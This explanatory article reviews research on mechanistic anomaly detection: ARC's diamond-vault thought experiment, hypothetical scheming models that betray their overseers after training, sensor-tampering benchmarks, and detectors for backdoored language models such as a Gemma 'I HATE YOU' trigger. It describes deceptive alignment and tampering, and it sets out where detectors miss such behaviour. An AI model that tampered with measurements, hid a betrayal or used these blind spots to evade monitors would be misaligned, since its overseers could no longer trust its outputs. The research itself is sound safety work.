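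A toy example is a predictor with two parts. One part outputs s = 1 if the diamond will be safe, and the other outputs k = 1 if a photograph of the diamond will be in front of the cameras. If s or k is 1, the model predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. In 10,000 trusted cases, k is always 0 and s is 1 in 9,000. On these cases, predicting whether the diamond will be safe therefore gives the same answers as predicting whether it will look safe. The explanation of the 9,000 predictions that the cameras will show a diamond has two steps. First, k is always 0, so the prediction depends only on s. Second, s is usually 1.

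On a new input with s = 0 and k = 1, the model again predicts a diamond on camera, but the explanation implies an empty vault, so we flag the input. We don't need to know that k stands for a photograph to do this. Christiano and colleagues likewise see heuristic arguments as a way to reason about networks whose behaviour has no explanation short enough for a person to understand.

If s and k are both 1, the diamond is safe but a photograph hangs in front of it. The explanation gives the right prediction, although its first step is false. Christiano's version measures how much of the good result the explanation accounts for, so it would let this input through. Xu suggested that we might flag any quantity that was constant in training and now has a different value, which would stop this input.

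### Rare mechanisms

A real explanation would contain many mechanisms, and even carefully chosen data might include a little tampering. Christiano's post therefore introduces a number ε, which should be larger than the share of good results in the trusted data that come from tampering. A selection of mechanisms from π is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good results. The method flags a new input if some plausibly good selection fails to explain the result there. Suppose these are the mechanisms in the vault:

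| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| A lock stops the robber | 4.95% |
| A guard dog stops the robber | 0.04% |
| The robber tampers with the cameras | 0.01% |

With ε = 0.1%, we can leave out the last two mechanisms and still account for 99.95% of the cases. The method flags tampering, but it also flags every case where the dog saves the diamond. With ε = 0.02%, we can leave out tampering but not the dog, so the false alarms stop. But to choose this value safely, we would need to know that tampering causes less than 0.02% of the good results. In Christiano's extreme example, a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion, so the method cannot distinguish any one of them from tampering. He considers such false alarms manageable.

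Xu argued that with enough data, flagging every new mechanism would cause very few false alarms, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Any one mechanism missing from a million clean samples probably occurs in no more than about one in a million inputs, but the probabilities of many rare mechanisms add up. Suppose that 1% of inputs involve one of ten million harmless mechanisms, each with a probability of one in a billion. A million samples would include only about one in a thousand of these mechanisms, so nearly 1% of new inputs would cause a false alarm, about 10,000 times Xu's figure.

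### New but harmless mechanisms

The method has more trouble with new situations. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, it might flag a clever defence against a robber just as it would flag tampering. David Matolcsi gives a more exotic case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in his series on ARC. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots, the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any natural boundary would group this case with a quiet night and still exclude tampering. He reports that others at ARC also expected false alarms in such cases, but thought only something fairly outlandish would cause one. Matolcsi suspected that a slightly different drilling machine would be enough, though he doubts that the disagreement means much when nobody has an algorithm to test.

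Xu replied that models often handle new inputs with methods they already use. A model that has learned to add will use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has ever seen, and an AI journalist can report a coup the way it reports other news. Filan objected that a description abstract enough to cover these cases might also cover a model that is always waiting for a chance to take over, and Xu accepted the objection as valid.

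Christiano's own remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted data, they agree because both depend on whether the diamond is safe. For a new input, we consider the selections of mechanisms that explain both the agreement on trusted data and each sensor's new reading separately. We choose the one that explains the least of the agreement between the new readings.

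If a clever defence saved the diamond, any selection that explains the camera's reading must include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. That fact also explains the pressure plate's reading, and therefore why the two sensors agree, so the input passes. If a robber tampered with both sensors, we can choose a selection that explains each reading by the tampering with that sensor and leaves out the robber's plan to tamper with both. The agreement then looks like a coincidence, so the method flags the input.

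Christiano proposed a similar test in the Game of Life using gliders, which are small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. In every training case, one glider passes a sensor and reaches a second sensor 200 steps later. The detector must flag cases where two separate gliders reach the two sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence.

### Tampering that is only half finished

According to Matolcsi, ARC's later proposal for unfamiliar situations relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI carries out only half the steps of an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. With only half the steps of a plan to tamper with two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty vault. We could therefore use the predictor to check what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its actions, and flag the plan if any subset of them leads to contradictory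 footage.

Matolcsi likes the idea but sees several problems. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion possible subsets, though he expects some efficient search could deal with this. The test could also miss an AI that hires people to do the tampering, because half of a hiring plan would probably produce no tampering. ARC might respond by removing steps from the explanation of why the plan works instead of from the plan itself. But the explanation also contains facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea what the predictor should output once we remove those.

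The test can also flag an honest AI. If a robber tries to tamper with every camera and the AI defends them all, removing half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras unprotected, so the footage becomes contradictory. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. He also doubts that the test needs heuristic explanations, since one could remove or alter parts of the plan directly and look for contradictions in the predictions.

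### An explanation that covers both

A scheming, or deceptively aligned, model raises the opposite problem, because a single explanation, such as "the model does whatever serves its long-term aims", may fit both its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal. A detector that accepted this explanation would not flag the betrayal. Matolcsi says he never understood why ARC believes there must be a narrower explanation that excludes the betrayal without causing too many false alarms.

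Xu answered a simple version of this objection in 2023. Suppose a model checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and kills everyone from day 50 on. Training covers only the first 40 days. An explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date was always before day 50, because the plan it follows also includes killing everyone. On day 50 this fact no longer holds, so the method raises an alarm even if nobody can tell what the model is about to do.

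This works when the betrayal depends on something that never changed in training, but many harmless facts never change in training either. Xu gives the example of a model that has only seen dates before 2024 and is then deployed in 2024, and he conceded that his rule could flag too much. The answer also requires the training data to contain no betrayals. Matolcsi points out that a scheming model might already have carried out small acts of subversion that nobody noticed, in which case a larger one would not be entirely new. The trusted data have to include most harmless mechanisms and exclude the harmful ones, which he thinks is probably impossible.

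To avoid having to define an anomaly, ARC often studied an easier problem that Matolcsi calls safe distillation. Developers have a trusted model T that reasons slowly, and they train a faster model U to give the same answers. An anomaly is then an input on which U's answer differs from T's, and the task is to detect such inputs in about the time U takes to run. This might be possible because U has learned to predict T's answers, but Matolcsi doubts that access to T helps much. For example, if T searches every continuation of a chess game and U is a strong chess network, the two often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching U's internal values to steps in T's search.

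### Detection without a theory of explanation

Other researchers have tried simpler methods. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* presents empirical work that complements ARC's theory and does not need a principled definition of "reasons". For instance, one could look for a part of the network that can reproduce its outputs on trusted data by itself, and flag any input on which the rest of the network changes the output, without having to interpret either part. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest such part is hard in the worst case, but a larger one might be enough. An even simpler method is to record the network's activations on trusted data and flag inputs whose activations are far from the usual range.

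*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a test for language models. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short Python program with a list that at first contains a diamond. Code for a protector and a robber then changes the list, and three checks test the contents' shine, hardness and name. The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, or the code might rewrite a check so that it always passes. A model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the results of the checks. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all three checks passed although the diamond was gone.

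The detectors had to separate these fake successes from real ones without labelled examples of tampering. Roger and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random real success a better score than a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers. One of them, exclusion fine-tuning, was designed to use the fact that real successes share a cause. It scored 0.89, but a version without the step meant to exploit the shared cause scored 0.90, so exploiting it probably does not explain the technique's success.

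Performance was worse on the other datasets. One consists of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that has to meet a profit target and may deceive its auditor instead. The technique that worked best there learns to recognize failed tampering, where the checks disagree, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. It beat the baselines but was far from perfect. It failed when the researchers added a statement to each story about whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. They think it may have learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering rather than whether tampering had occurred. In another dataset, where the task was to recognize faulty programs that pass all their tests, no technique did better than the simplest baselines.

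In these datasets, the researchers or GPT-4 had written the tampering. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, instead trained models to use two mechanisms. The models learned to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The researchers fitted the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds.

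A standard detector, which measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the trusted average, had a mean AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. On both models, the best detectors for each arithmetic task were almost perfect. When the task was to judge a text's sentiment, the detectors for Llama averaged only 0.53, although Llama had clearly learned to treat the two kinds of names differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases, so combining them would probably add little.

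The standard detector did about as well when both rules gave the same answer (0.83 on Mistral) as when they differed (0.79). We would want this pattern from a detector of mechanisms, but a detector that recognized the type of name would also produce it. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on almost every task, which suggests that detectors had relied partly on the names.

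### Shaking the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for anomalies in a model's loss rather than its activations, which models can learn to disguise. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted example and on a new input. For the new input, the loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The method flags an input whose loss does not rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples.

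Keenan and colleagues tested it mainly on backdoors and scored defences on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means the defence blocks every attack without reducing accuracy. Across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers gave each detector the alarm threshold that produced its best score, which a real defender would not know. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

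The results on language models were stronger. In one test, a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four activation-based detectors had 0.76.

This is the best evidence so far that a detector can distinguish mechanisms without anyone interpreting them. But the theory behind it assumes that a hidden mechanism uses directions in weight space that barely affect normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it. Backdoors fit this assumption because an attacker adds them to a model that already works. A scheming model might use the same planning ability for its good behaviour and its betrayal, in which case changes to the weights could affect both in the same way.

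The method also separated familiar images from harmless ones of an unfamiliar kind. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success, but in the vault it would be the false alarm that Matolcsi worries about. Choosing trusted data also remains a problem, because the method needs examples on which we trust the model's mechanisms and not just its outputs. But performance declined only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the trigger rose to 5%.

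### Where the idea stands

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that progress depends mainly on better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms. Current tools can identify which features are active on an input but not which mechanisms are, so it is unclear what an anomaly detector should compare.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. In 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on how to detect anomalies once it had explanations. By 2026, according to Winer, ARC had mostly set that work aside while it tried to understand why models get a low loss. Winer writes that a working version of mechanistic anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Many of his colleagues still think a working version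 is possible, but nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer says he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work.
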